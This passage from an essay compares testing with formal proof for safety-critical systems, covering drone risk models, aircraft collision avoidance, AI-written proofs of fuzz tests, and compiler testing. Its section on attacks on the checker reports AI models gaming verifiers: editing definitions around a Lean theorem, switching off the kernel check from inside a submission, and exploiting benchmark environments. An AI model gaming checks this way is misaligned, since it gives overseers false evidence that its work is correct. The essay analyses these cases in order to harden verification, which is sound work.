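Skill matters as well, and attackers can now automate some of it. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked language models to break published image-classifier defences without human help. Their agent broke 75% of the defences written as exercises but only 13% of the real ones. An agent with a stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. Models have improved greatly since early 2025, so current ones can probably break more. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) concludes that withstanding a fixed set of attacks does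 not show that a defence is robust.

The argument is strong when dangerous inputs exist, the opponent can supply them, and there are too many possible inputs for the testers to try them all. It is much weaker for the drone with the three-step jammer, where a computer can try every possible mission. It is also weak when the inputs come from nature, because nobody chooses the rain to make the drone fail. Testers may also have advantages, such as access to the system's code and time to fix the faults they find.

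Testing is also weaker evidence if a system can recognise a test and behave differently elsewhere.

A proof rules out violations of the specification only for the inputs and actions in the world model. If the specification prohibits a drone from colliding and the model lets a jammer interfere with the drone's sensor, the proof covers all the interference the model allows. It doesn't cover an attacker shooting the drone down, because the model doesn't include that action.

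### Gaps in the specification

A developer who trains a controller until the verifier accepts it is searching for any controller that satisfies the formal requirement. The drone's specification requires only that it not collide within 1,000 steps. A controller that never takes off meets this specification, and the proof that it does is correct. The search may also favour controllers that benefit from errors in the world model.

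Dalrymple and colleagues connect such gaps with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. A simple measure of harm may match human judgement in normal situations but stop matching it once an optimiser is set to score well on that measure. They therefore expect systems that plan better to need more accurate specifications. They also want specifications that can be fully satisfied, so that further optimisation brings no gain.

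Mathematicians face the same problem with Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five collections of Lean problems and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all. Their automatic checks raised 4,833 warnings, some of them about copies of the same problem. A machine could confirm the fault in 398 of these warnings, for instance by finding a counterexample or showing that the conditions contradicted one another. Any conclusion follows from contradictory conditions, so a proof of such a statement is worthless even though it is valid.

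Other faults come from the way Lean handles numbers. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. If an engineer used natural numbers to model the car approaching an obstacle, the safety margin, calculated as the gap minus the stopping distance, could never be negative. She could then prove that the margin never falls below zero even for a car that crashes.

A failed proof often exposes a specification that is too strong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about how to interpret such claims, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because it allows zeros (0³ + 0³ = 0³), so it has no valid proof. A specification that is too weak is more dangerous because the proof succeeds. According to the post, about 38 of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026 came with code that doesn't state the paper's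 main result. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily assume so.

Checking the statement can take a lot of work. Axiom, an AI company, produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the definitions behind its statement take up about 5,600 lines. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully. A detailed world model and its specification could easily be as long.

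When a proof took experts years, readers could reasonably assume that the experts had chosen a property worth proving. Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that AI has made proofs so plentiful that this assumption is no longer safe.

### Attacks on the checker

AI systems have repeatedly found ways to pass automatic tests without doing the task. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) lists documented cases from several programming tests. On SWE-bench, agents exploited the history of the code they had to repair, and on RE-Bench they altered software while it was running. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent in training learned to fill its answers with increasingly complex code, which confused the language model judge into passing them. The developers stopped this by adding a check on the style of the answers.

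Proof checkers do not escape this pressure. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, trained a model to write Lean proofs and rewarded it when an automatic pipeline accepted them. Around the 80th training step, the pass rate suddenly shot up. The pipeline checked that Lean accepted the file and that the target theorem was unchanged, but the model could edit the definitions and commands around the theorem. Wang and colleagues added a stricter check and resumed training from that step. They then compared the cheating model with the repaired one on 1,024 problems:

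| Checks applied | Accepted from the cheating model | Accepted from the repaired model |
|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts the file | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| The target theorem is also unchanged | 97.6% | 68.6% |
| A stricter inspection also finds no cheating | 27.9% | 48.7% |

The cheating model looked much better by the original standard, although it had produced far fewer valid proofs. Some of its outputs were true theorems, but the pipeline's acceptance of a statement was no longer good evidence that the statement was true.

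In other cases, proofs passed without the kernel checking them in the ordinary way. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe at least three published proofs from the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that passed because of a bug in an older version of Lean. *BenchShield* (2026) describes an agent that switched off the kernel's check from inside its own submission. A separate, isolated program then rebuilt the project from scratch and gave it full marks, because the submission carried the instruction to skip the check.

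In all these cases, the model bypassed the kernel or the rules around it. The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a claim about sequences of whole numbers, and the kernel accepted it. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions, so it could accept a proof of any statement. According to a release note from Lean (2026), the bug could be exploited even under the procedure that Lean recommends for proofs from untrusted sources. The developers released a fix within days.

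The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a second checker that another programmer had written independently. Nanoda did not have the kernel's bug, but the proof exploited a different one at the same point, which the current version had already fixed. A third checker shared the kernel's bug because its developer had copied the design of that part. As with the separately written programs that Butler and Finelli discussed, two checkers whose faults coincide give much less protection than two that fail independently, and an optimiser may search for the places where the faults coincide.

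The whole system around the kernel needs protection too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean displaying marks of approval beside a nonsensical proof. The fault was outside the kernel, in a basic function for cutting up text.

More simulation runs reduce sampling error, but rerunning a faulty checker repeats the same mistakes. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts one bad controller in a million. That hardly matters for a single controller picked in advance, but a training program that tries ten million bad controllers would get about ten false acceptances on average. Catching them requires repairing the checker or using a different one.

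*Can You Hear the Shape of a Lean Soundness Bug* predicts that agents will learn to attack proof tools if they must produce a proof to succeed in training. The LongCat case supports this prediction for the software around the kernel. The kernel bugs are weaker evidence, because people were looking for them or directing the AI that used them. But Lean's note on an earlier release (2026) credits GPT-5.6 Sol with helping to find another kernel bug that same July, so the necessary skill already exists.

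Developers can make such attacks much harder by finalizing the model and the specification before training starts, keeping them where the system cannot edit them, and running up-to-date independent checkers on every final proof. De Moura reports that an OpenAI system later found several more mistakes in the kernel and that nanoda caught all of them. Where a short certificate exists, as it does for the drone, a reader can also check it by hand.

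## Systems that were both tested and proved

Engineers have applied both testing and proof to a few real systems, including an airliner collision avoidance system, more than a hundred software libraries and a compiler. The two methods often found different faults. But the tests and proofs rarely used exactly the same model, so one method may have missed a fault only because its model left that fault out.

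### Collision avoidance for airliners

ACAS X warns pilots about nearby aircraft and advises them to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. It replaces an older system called TCAS, which Lee describes as very successful but not designed for denser traffic, where it would produce many more nuisance alerts. The developers of ACAS X used a computer to generate its rules rather than writing them by hand. They described the motion of aircraft in a probabilistic model, set penalties for near collisions and unnecessary alerts, and had the computer find the advice with the lowest expected penalty in every state. The system looks up this advice in a large table during flight. The developers also needed tests in a more detailed model to look for errors in the first one.

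*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a simulator with models of the sensors, the aircraft and the pilots. A failure is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The stress test steers the simulation by choosing the seeds of its random number generators, so it does not need access to every part of the simulator.

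Lee used adaptive stress testing, which searches for the most likely path to a failure, on prototypes that the US Federal Aviation Administration supplied, in encounters involving two or three aircraft. Lee also searched for encounters in which ACAS X and TCAS performed differently. No system can prevent every near collision, for instance if the other aircraft turns sharply at the last moment, so an encounter that only ACAS X handles badly is more likely to reveal a fault its developers can fix than one that both systems handle badly.

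According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), the team also ran two major series of scripted flight tests while developing ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft. A nine-month operational evaluation across the United States followed. Flight tests cover far fewer encounters than a simulator, but they also help engineers check the simulator itself.

In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) worked out the positions and speeds from which a given piece of advice to a pilot is safe. They proved the result with a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. Their model assumes that the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed and that the pilot follows the advice. It does not fix the pilot's exact acceleration, so the proof covers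 every way of complying.

A simplified calculation shows what such a safe region looks like. Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude, and the system advises one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. If the aircraft accelerates upwards at 8 feet per second squared, it reaches that rate after 3.1 seconds and has gained 39 feet. It needs another 2.4 seconds to gain the remaining 61 feet of the required 100. The advice is safe if the pilot responds at least 5.6 seconds before the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally. If the pilot takes five seconds to react, the system has to give the advice at least 10.6 seconds before that point.

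Jeannin and colleagues compared their safe regions with the advice in a development version of the ACAS X table and found cases where the two conflicted. In these cases, a pilot could follow the advice and still have a near mid-air collision, though the system might prevent it by changing its advice as the aircraft approach each other. The developers could still learn from these cases, since better initial advice may be available.

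The simulator and the proof used different models. The simulator included noisy sensors and aircraft that manoeuvre, but each run used only one pilot response. The proof covered all permitted responses but assumed that the other aircraft flew straight. The conflicts show that a proof can expose doubtful advice in a system undergoing extensive simulation, but they do not show that simulation in the proof's own model would have missed that advice.

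### The neural-network version

ACAS Xu, a related system for unmanned aircraft, gives advice on turning left or right. Its table was too large for existing aircraft computers, so researchers trained neural networks to imitate it. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) reduced the storage needed by a factor of about 1,000. In their simulations, the networks made the system safer and more efficient.

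Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) had already proved properties of an early set of these networks in *Reluplex*. The set had 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network had 300 hidden units that were either active or inactive, giving 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations. The verifier, also called Reluplex, split a unit into its two cases only when necessary, which made many of the proofs feasible.

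The researchers checked ten properties, such as whether a network would ever report no conflict when an intruder was straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved most of them for the networks they tried, found counterexamples to two, and sometimes ran out of time. One counterexample confirmed a discrepancy that had already appeared in simulations and gave an exact input that produced it.

Each of these properties concerns a single piece of advice, so a network could satisfy all ten and still steer an aircraft into a collision through a series of decisions. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore analysed the networks together with the motion of both aircraft. They divided the possible states into small cells, started from the cells that contain collisions and worked backwards to find where those collisions could have begun. When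 this approximate model allowed a collision, they made the cells smaller until the model no longer allowed it or they found a collision in the original system.

The model's assumptions favour the system. The sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every turn instruction immediately and exactly, and the intruder only flies straight. Collisions still occur in the model. They are stronger evidence against the system than collisions in a harsher model would be, because a late response or a swerving intruder can't have caused them.

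In one of their traces, the distance between the aircraft falls from about 4,200 feet to 2,300 feet over nine seconds, while the networks keep advising a weak right turn of 1.5 degrees per second. The advice then changes to a strong right turn of 3 degrees per second, at the same step as the system switches to the network for a shorter time to conflict. Two seconds later, the aircraft are less than 1,800 feet apart and five seconds remain before they lose vertical separation.

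The good simulation results are compatible with the collisions, because a network can improve the average over simulated encounters while failing in a few unusual geometries. The studies may not have used the same networks, and the collisions involve an early prototype, not the table-based system or a product in service. A closer comparison would draw millions of random encounters from Bak and Tran's model and count how many end in a collision. If one in a hundred did, ordinary simulation would have been enough to find them.

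### Fuzz tests turned into theorems

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presents a study in which the tests and proofs were much more alike. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal verification company, on open-source libraries that Google's OSS-Fuzz project tests continuously. For each library, OSS-Fuzz uses a fuzz test, a short program that passes an input to the library's functions. A fuzzer runs this program on huge numbers of altered inputs and checks for crashes.

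In *Pre-QED*, Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) turn each fuzz test into a theorem. A compiler combines the test and the library into one program for RISC-V, a type of processor. It also inserts checks that make the program crash when it misuses memory or performs an operation that C leaves undefined. Another program generates the formal statement that the test never fails. Anthropic's model Claude writes a proof of this statement, and the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq checks it.

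If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library and has to prove the statement for the repaired version. An agent could make a program safe by removing most of its functionality, so the developers penalised repairs, rewarded proofs about which inputs a repair affected, and audited every change.

The study covered 239 of these tests, or entry points, in 123 libraries. The proof shows that for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program ends normally, without a memory error or a failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try a noticeable fraction of them. The proof also covers every response from the operating system and every arrangement of memory that the model allows, while a fuzzing run tests only the responses it happens to get.

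Attempts to prove the theorems exposed hundreds of bugs, and Anthropic says some had gone unnoticed for years. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, mentions a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Lim and colleagues say fuzzing was unlikely to reach some of the bugs, such as those that need an input of tens of megabytes. Press accounts say one such input was about 20 MB.

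A fuzzer can miss a bug of this kind because fuzzers usually favour short inputs, which run faster. Suppose a program counts the bytes it has read in a 24-bit counter, which returns to zero after 16,777,216 bytes. If no test input is longer than 1 MB, the failure has zero probability under the sampling distribution, so a billion more runs will not reveal it. A tester who thought of the counter could find the bug with one long file.

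Press accounts also describe a direct comparison in which random testing missed five of seven planted bugs and the proof attempts missed none. The proof result is expected, because a bug that crashes the test on an input the theorem covers makes the theorem false. The experiment therefore checks whether the pipeline works as intended more than it measures how often proof succeeds.

The result for random testing is very uncertain. Even if the seven bugs were a random sample from a larger population, the 95% interval for the share that fuzzing misses would run from 29% to 96%. But someone chose them, and a different choice could have made fuzzing look much better or much worse.

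### The size and cost of the proofs

OpenNET gives the total length of the proofs as about 180 million lines. A typical program has 18,000 machine instructions and a proof of about 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction. This is too much for anyone to read, but reading it is unnecessary if the proof checker's kernel is sound. People still have to examine the test, the formal statement, and the models of the processor and the operating system.

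EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. For comparison, Lim and colleagues cite seL4, a small operating system kernel that took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify. The comparison overstates the time saved, because the seL4 proof shows that the kernel meets its specification, which is a much stronger result than showing that it doesn't crash. The newer method also replaces much of the labour with computing, and Lim and colleagues list reducing the cost of the AI model's generated text among the next steps.

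*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of what stronger statements require. It describes using AI agents to prove security properties of the software library behind the messaging app Signal. The proofs apply to the unmodified machine code and are about 6.5 million lines long. They rely on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that the reader has to trust. A precise account of what it means for messages to stay secret is much longer than the requirement "never crashes".

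*Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026) describes work on part of a widely used compression library. People controlled the models and specifications, and agents wrote the proofs, using 1,595 sessions for one decoding function. The work exposed undefined behaviour when one of the decoders receives no input. Tests can easily miss such a fault because the compiled program often behaves sensibly anyway.

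### What the same test leaves out

Anthropic and Theorem's proofs apply to a restricted machine. According to EconoTimes, each program runs in a single thread, contains all its libraries in one file (static linking) and has a fixed memory limit. Many real programs run several threads at once and load libraries while running. The model cannot represent a crash caused by two threads writing to the same memory at the same time. OpenNET adds that the proofs do not cover hardware malfunctions.

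A more serious limitation comes from the fuzz tests, which their developers wrote to feed data to the library quickly. A typical test calls the same few functions in the same order every time, so the proof covers every input but only that sequence of calls.

Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small library that opens, reads and closes a data stream. The read function should never return more bytes than remain in the stream, but it mistakenly compares the number requested with the stream's total length. Suppose a program opens a 64-byte stream and requests 40 bytes twice. The first request is harmless. The second starts at byte 40 and passes the check because 40 is less than 64, so the function reads 16 bytes past the end.

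The fuzz test in the example reads only once, so it never triggers the bug. A fuzzer could run the test for years without a crash, and a proof that the test never crashes would be correct. The proof would add nothing to testing here, because both use the same incomplete account of what the library's users may do.

To measure the problem, Lim and colleagues took 29 libraries whose proofs were public and counted how many of each library's functions appeared in the test. They then had AI agents write broader tests, called verification harnesses. These treat the input as a list of instructions, so that different inputs call the functions in different orders, and skip any call that the library's rules forbid. The table gives some of the results:

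| Library | Functions in the original fuzz test | Functions in the broader test |
|---|---|---|
| cgif | 100% | 100% |
| zlib | 58.0% | 93.2% |
| bzip2 | 33.3% | 100% |
| zstd | 30.3% | 90.4% |
| libpcap | 9.4% | 88.7% |
| cjson | 6.5% | 100% |
| pupnp | 0.8% | 99.6% |
| Average of all 29 | 22.1% | 89.3% |

These percentages count every function equally, although programs use some functions far more than others. A proof with a low percentage may therefore cover more of a library's everyday use than the figure suggests. A high percentage can also be misleading, because a test may call every function but in only one order.

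When Lim and colleagues ran the broader tests as ordinary fuzz tests, they found new bugs that the earlier theorems did not cover. Those proofs were correct, but a user who saw only that a library had been "verified" might have thought such bugs impossible.

The broader tests are also much harder to prove safe. Since the calls can continue indefinitely, the prover needs an invariant that holds after any permitted series of them. In the example, the invariant is that the current position never goes beyond the end of the stream, which the faulty check fails to ensure. Real libraries need far more complicated invariants about memory that many functions share. Lim and colleagues have published their tests as challenges for future provers. A fuzzer can already use them, so for now testing can examine more of these libraries than the proofs do.

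### Random tests of a proved compiler

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves as the original program requires, according to formal models of the C language and of the processor. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested it along with several ordinary compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*.

Csmith generates random C programs that avoid undefined behaviour, so that each has only one correct result. Csmith's developers compiled each program with different compilers or settings and ran the compiled versions. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake. Nobody had to work out the right answer in advance, which is a common difficulty in testing. This method would miss a mistake that all the compilers shared.

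"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing, during which more than 325 previously unknown bugs were reported to compiler developers. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. This initially included CompCert, but its wrong results came from the front end, which reads the program and prepares it for the proved stages. One bug made CompCert treat a comparison between signed numbers as unsigned. CompCert's developers later extended the proof to cover more of the front end.

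The testers found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler they tested, where most of the optimisation happens, but found none in those stages of CompCert. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, they could no longer make the development version of CompCert produce wrong code. This is good evidence that the proved stages are correct, because the same tool had been so effective at finding bugs in the other compilers.

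Another fault came from the model of the processor. CompCert sometimes generated a PowerPC instruction with an offset of −44,432, although the instruction's 16-bit offset field cannot hold a number below −32,768. The formal model omitted this limit because its developers had relied on the assembler, which turns instructions into machine code, to reject such values. The assembler did reject them, so the compiler failed to produce a working program for some valid C code.

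The testers could find this fault because they used a real assembler, which is outside CompCert's processor model. If they had run the generated instructions only in that model, every offset would have worked, and neither the tests nor the proof would have revealed the fault.

### Fuzzing a proved compression program

The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a more recent experiment with a similar result. The target was lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents had written and proved in Lean. One of its main theorems states that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for files smaller than 1 GB. The experimenter removed the theorems and documentation before giving the code to a Claude agent, so that the agent would not give up on code it knew to be proved.

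The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, making 105,823,818 executions, and wrote 48 files by hand that imitated known attacks on compression software. It found no memory faults in the program's own code. The rule of three does not apply to these results, though it would give a failure probability below three in 100 million. The rule requires independent runs, and a fuzzer chooses new inputs based on earlier results.

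The agent did find two faults outside the proofs. One was in the part that reads ZIP archives, which had no theorems and used the file size stated in the archive without checking it. A 156-byte file with a stated size of several exabytes could crash the program when it tried to reserve that much memory.

The second fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum is too large for a 64-bit number and wraps around to 23. The program then gets a buffer of 23 bytes and may write far more data into it. Lean's proofs treat numbers and arrays as mathematical objects and assume the runtime implements them correctly, so no proof about lean-zip could reveal this fault.

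Random tests can also show whether a specification describes the intended system. OpenNET reports that Anthropic's project included an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of the language. The team ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both the new interpreter and CPython, the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, which leaves roughly 850 differences, all from known edge cases. The proof could not have found these differences if the formal description already contained them.

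### How much weight the comparisons can bear

Each of these studies compares one set of tests with one proof effort, and together they cover only a few kinds of software. Most of the programs are compilers or libraries that process data. They run on a processor and an operating system, which their developers can describe quite precisely. The aircraft studies had to model pilots and other traffic, and their results depended much more on the choice of model.

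The bug counts also depend on how good the tests were. OSS-Fuzz had tested the libraries continuously, so it is significant that it missed hundreds of bugs. But many of its tests called few functions, and long inputs may have been rare. The new bugs that Lim and colleagues found suggest that tests that called more functions and used long inputs more often could narrow the gap in bug counts without a proof.

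Another complication in the Anthropic study is that writing a proof requires the AI agent to examine the code instruction by instruction, so it may notice bugs simply by reading closely. A capable model with plenty of computing time might therefore have found some of the hundreds of bugs without writing a proof. A fair comparison would give the same model the same budget to look for bugs by any means except proof. Even if the model found as many bugs that way, only a proof could show that none remain within the proof's scope.

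The choice of cases also favours proof. The 239 entry points are only those for which Claude completed a proof. EconoTimes mentions that Anthropic also published specifications for targets it could not prove, so the 239 proofs do not represent a 100% success rate. Anthropic published proofs only for targets whose code Claude did not have to repair. Outsiders can check these proofs directly, but Lim and colleagues counted only 32 of the 123 libraries among them.

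If a library was repaired, the proof applies only to the repaired version, so anyone still using the old one has the bug and no guarantee. The people who ran these studies also have interests in the outcome. Anthropic sells the model that wrote the proofs, and Lim and colleagues come from a group that has worked on fuzzing for a decade. Machine-checked proofs and reproducible crashes are hard to distort, but researchers can more easily choose favourable examples or describe the results generously.

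A larger experiment with planted bugs could settle much of this. The organisers would fix the model and the bugs in advance, include bugs that occur only after unusual series of calls, and give testers and provers equal computing time. Seven bugs are too few, because even if a method caught all seven, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar bugs it misses would be 35%. Bringing that bound below 5% would take at least 59 bugs, even if the method caught them all.

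## Estimating the error that both methods inherit from the model

The proofs about CompCert and lean-zip did not rule out faults that their models left out, and simulation in the same models would not have found them either. Critics of formal verification therefore argue that a proof's extra certainty is worth little when the world model is wrong. Whether they are right depends on how large the model error is and whether the proof has to rely on a single model.

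### How far the real risk can be from the modelled one

For any state s, let d(s) be the distance between the real and modelled probabilities of the next state. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, or the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one set of probabilities into the other. If the drone's sensor drops out with probability 0.0011 and the model assumes 0.001, the distance is 0.0001.

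Now imagine two missions that start in the same state, one in reality and one in the model. While both are in state s, shared random numbers can take them to the same next state with probability 1 − d(s). Until they part, they have the same history, so either both have failed or neither has. The two failure probabilities can therefore differ by at most the chance that the missions part before the end:

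|p_real − p_model| ≤ E[d(s₀) + d(s₁) + … + d(s_{T−1})].

Here T is the number of steps, and E is an average over the states the system visits. The inequality holds whether the system runs in the model or in reality.

In reinforcement learning, a version of this result for expected rewards is called the simulation lemma. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace it to Kearns and Singh (2002) and tighten its bound. They show that if d(s) never exceeds ε, at least (1 − ε)ᵗ of the probability in the two worlds still overlaps after t steps. The failure probabilities then differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ, which is slightly less than Tε. Dalrymple and colleagues use the same expression to show how a guarantee weakens when the world model may be wrong at each step.

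With an error of at most 0.00001 per step, the difference over 1,000 steps is at most about 0.01. The engineer has to add this to the in-model figure, whether that figure came from sampling or from proof:

| Evidence from the world model | Limit on the real failure probability, if the model errs by up to 0.00001 per step | The same limit, if it errs by up to 10⁻¹² per step |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 clean runs, at 95% confidence | 0.011 | 0.001 |
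| 3 billion clean runs, at 95% confidence | 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| A proof that no failure is possible | 0.01 | 10⁻⁹ |

Replacing 3,000 simulation runs with a proof lowers the limit by less than a tenth with the less accurate model and by a factor of a million with the more accurate one. With the more accurate model, 3 billion runs without a failure would give a limit only twice as high as the proof does.

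A model error can change the crash probability by almost as much as the bound allows. Suppose the model leaves out a propeller fault that destroys the drone with probability 0.00001 at each step. A proof might correctly show that the drone never crashes in the model, while almost 1% of real missions end in a crash. Many errors have a much smaller effect than the bound allows. If the dropout probability is 0.0011 instead of 0.001, the bound allows a difference of 0.1, but the collision probability rises only from about 1 in a billion to 1.5 in a billion. An engineer who knows what kind of error to expect can often calculate a much tighter bound than the general formula gives.

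Measuring the error is harder than calculating its effect. To show at 95% confidence that unmodelled faults occur in fewer than one step in 100,000, she needs about 300,000 real steps, or 300 missions, without such a fault. For one step in 10¹², she needs 3 billion real missions. Butler and Finelli described this problem for testing a system, and here it applies to testing the system's model. Accuracy of that order has to be justified by an argument about how the system works, which is possible for a digital circuit.

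### The drone in the rain

Suppose rain makes the dropouts cluster. The sensor still drops out with probability 0.001 when it was working at the previous step, but each dropout is followed by another with probability 0.5. A series of dropouts begins about once per mission on average. A collision requires four dropouts in a row, so each series causes one with probability 0.5³, or 0.125. After allowing for missions with no dropouts or with several series, the collision probability per mission is about 0.12.

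An engineer who assumes independence will still calculate a risk of about one in a billion, whether she simulates or uses the barrier certificate. Both calculations are correct for her model, but the real risk is more than 100 million times higher.

She might have had good reason to trust the model. Its predictions are exact whenever the sensor is working, which is about 99.9% of the time, so its average error per step in a simulated mission is 0.0005. She could have seen the risk from the general bound, which allows a difference of about 0.5 over the mission, but only if she had known how badly the model predicts the step after a dropout.

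Getting the overall dropout rate right doesn't help much either. If she had measured that 0.1% of all steps are dropouts but hadn't noticed that they cluster, the real collision probability would still be about 6%.

An engineer who looks for this error can find it with little testing. A sensor left running in the rain for 100,000 steps would produce about 100 series of dropouts, and about half of them would last longer than one step. If dropouts were independent of each other, two in a row would be expected only once in about ten such tests.

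### Proving a bound for many models at once

If the model is fixed and gives every event a probability, a formal proof and simulation testing inherit the same error from it. But a proof can also cover a set of models.

Suppose the engineer assumes only that the sensor drops out with probability at most 0.001 after a working step and at most q after a dropout. She can reuse the drone's certificate with the values 0, q³, q², q and 1. The expected value rises by at most 0.001 × q³ per step from zero dropouts and does not rise from the other states, so the collision probability over 1,000 steps is at most q³. With q = 0.5, the bound is 0.125, which is close to the true figure for the drone in the rain and high enough to alert her to the danger.

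The proof covers every model in the set, including those in which the weather changes during the mission. It also shows her what to measure:

| Highest assumed chance that another dropout follows a dropout | Proved limit on the collision probability | Single dropouts she must observe, with no repeat, to support the assumption at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | about 30 |
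| 0.01 | one in a million | about 300 |
| 0.001 | one in a billion | about 3,000 |

Three hundred observed dropouts, which take about 300,000 steps of sensor data, would support a limit of one in a million. Supporting the same limit with real flights would take 3 million missions without a failure. The model's structure makes the smaller sample sufficient, but only if a third or fourth dropout is no more likely than a second. These data cannot test that assumption, and it could easily be wrong, because two dropouts in a row are a sign of heavy rain, which would make further dropouts more likely.

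An interval Markov model applies this idea to a whole transition table. Each entry is a range instead of a single probability, and the real value may lie anywhere in the range as long as the probabilities in each row add up to 1. To find the worst case, a program gives every outcome its minimum probability and then assigns what is left to the most dangerous outcomes first. Suppose a crash has a probability between 0.1 and 0.3, a near miss between 0.2 and 0.5, and a safe step between 0.4 and 0.8. The minimums add up to 0.7, which leaves 0.3. The program adds 0.2 to the crash probability, bringing it to its maximum, and the other 0.1 to the near miss. It repeats this for every state, working backwards from the end of the mission.

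According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), researchers have planned for the worst case over such sets since at least 2005. The tools for doing so are less developed than those for ordinary models. In a 2023 comparison of verification software by Andriushchenko and colleagues, PRISM was the only tool in the category for uncertain models, and the organisers ran no experiments there.

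Worst-case calculations can be too pessimistic. Suppose a system fails if a coin lands heads and then tails, and nobody knows how biased the coin is. For any fixed bias, the failure probability is at most 0.25. An interval model usually lets the bias change between tosses, so the worst-case failure probability is 1.

A tester can vary the parameters in simulation too. If she draws a new value of q between 0 and 0.5 for each mission, about 3% of missions end in a collision, so 100 missions have about a 95% chance of including at least one. Engineers call this domain randomisation, and Dalrymple and colleagues list it among the ways to obtain stronger evidence from tests. Anyone who thinks to include the range in a proof could also include it in the simulator, probably in less time.

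The methods differ when the dangerous values are hard to find. With 30 uncertain parameters, there are about a billion combinations of minimum and maximum values, and the worst combination may lie between those extremes. A proof over the set covers every combination and does not depend on a distribution that the tester had to make up. For the drone, the tester needs to simulate only the highest value of q because she can see that the risk only rises with q, but that observation is again a small proof.

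A set of models can also fail to include the real world. If dropouts repeat with probability 0.9 in a storm, the bound for q = 0.5 no longer applies. The engineer could allow every value up to 1, but the bound would then be 1, which is useless to her. No range of dropout probabilities covers ice on the wings, because ice is not in the transition table.

### Why optimisation leads to the model's errors

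So far we have assumed that the drone's behaviour is fixed. The problem gets worse when a planner chooses the behaviour based on its results in the model, because the planner is then likely to choose plans whose risks the model underestimates.

Suppose a delivery drone can fly inland past a power line or along a foggy coast without one. The model correctly gives the inland route a collision probability of one in a million. It gives the coastal route one in a billion, but it ignores the way dropouts cluster in fog, and about 12% of coastal missions end in a collision. A planner that minimises the modelled risk will choose the coast. If all the earlier flights were inland, the engineers might have checked the model against thousands of them and found no error.

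A proof inside the model does not help, because it would only confirm that the coastal route has a collision probability below one in a billion in the model. Selecting a policy does not make such a proof invalid, but it can make the proved statement a much worse guide to the real world, because the error bound counts only errors in states that the chosen policy visits. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) states the simulation lemma in this form, with the error averaged over the policy's own states and actions. A low average error on old data is therefore weak evidence that the model is accurate for a policy that visits new states.

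Researchers have long known about this problem. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* cites a 1996 paper by Schneider on learned controllers that uses the word "exploit" in roughly this sense. In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller entirely inside a learned model. The controller took advantage of the model's mistakes, and they countered this by making the model noisier. Others kept the simulated episodes short so that errors had less time to build up. The survey *World Models* (2026) lists the problem as a persistent challenge and describes extreme cases in which an agent finds behaviour that scores unrealistically well in the model but fails in the real environment.

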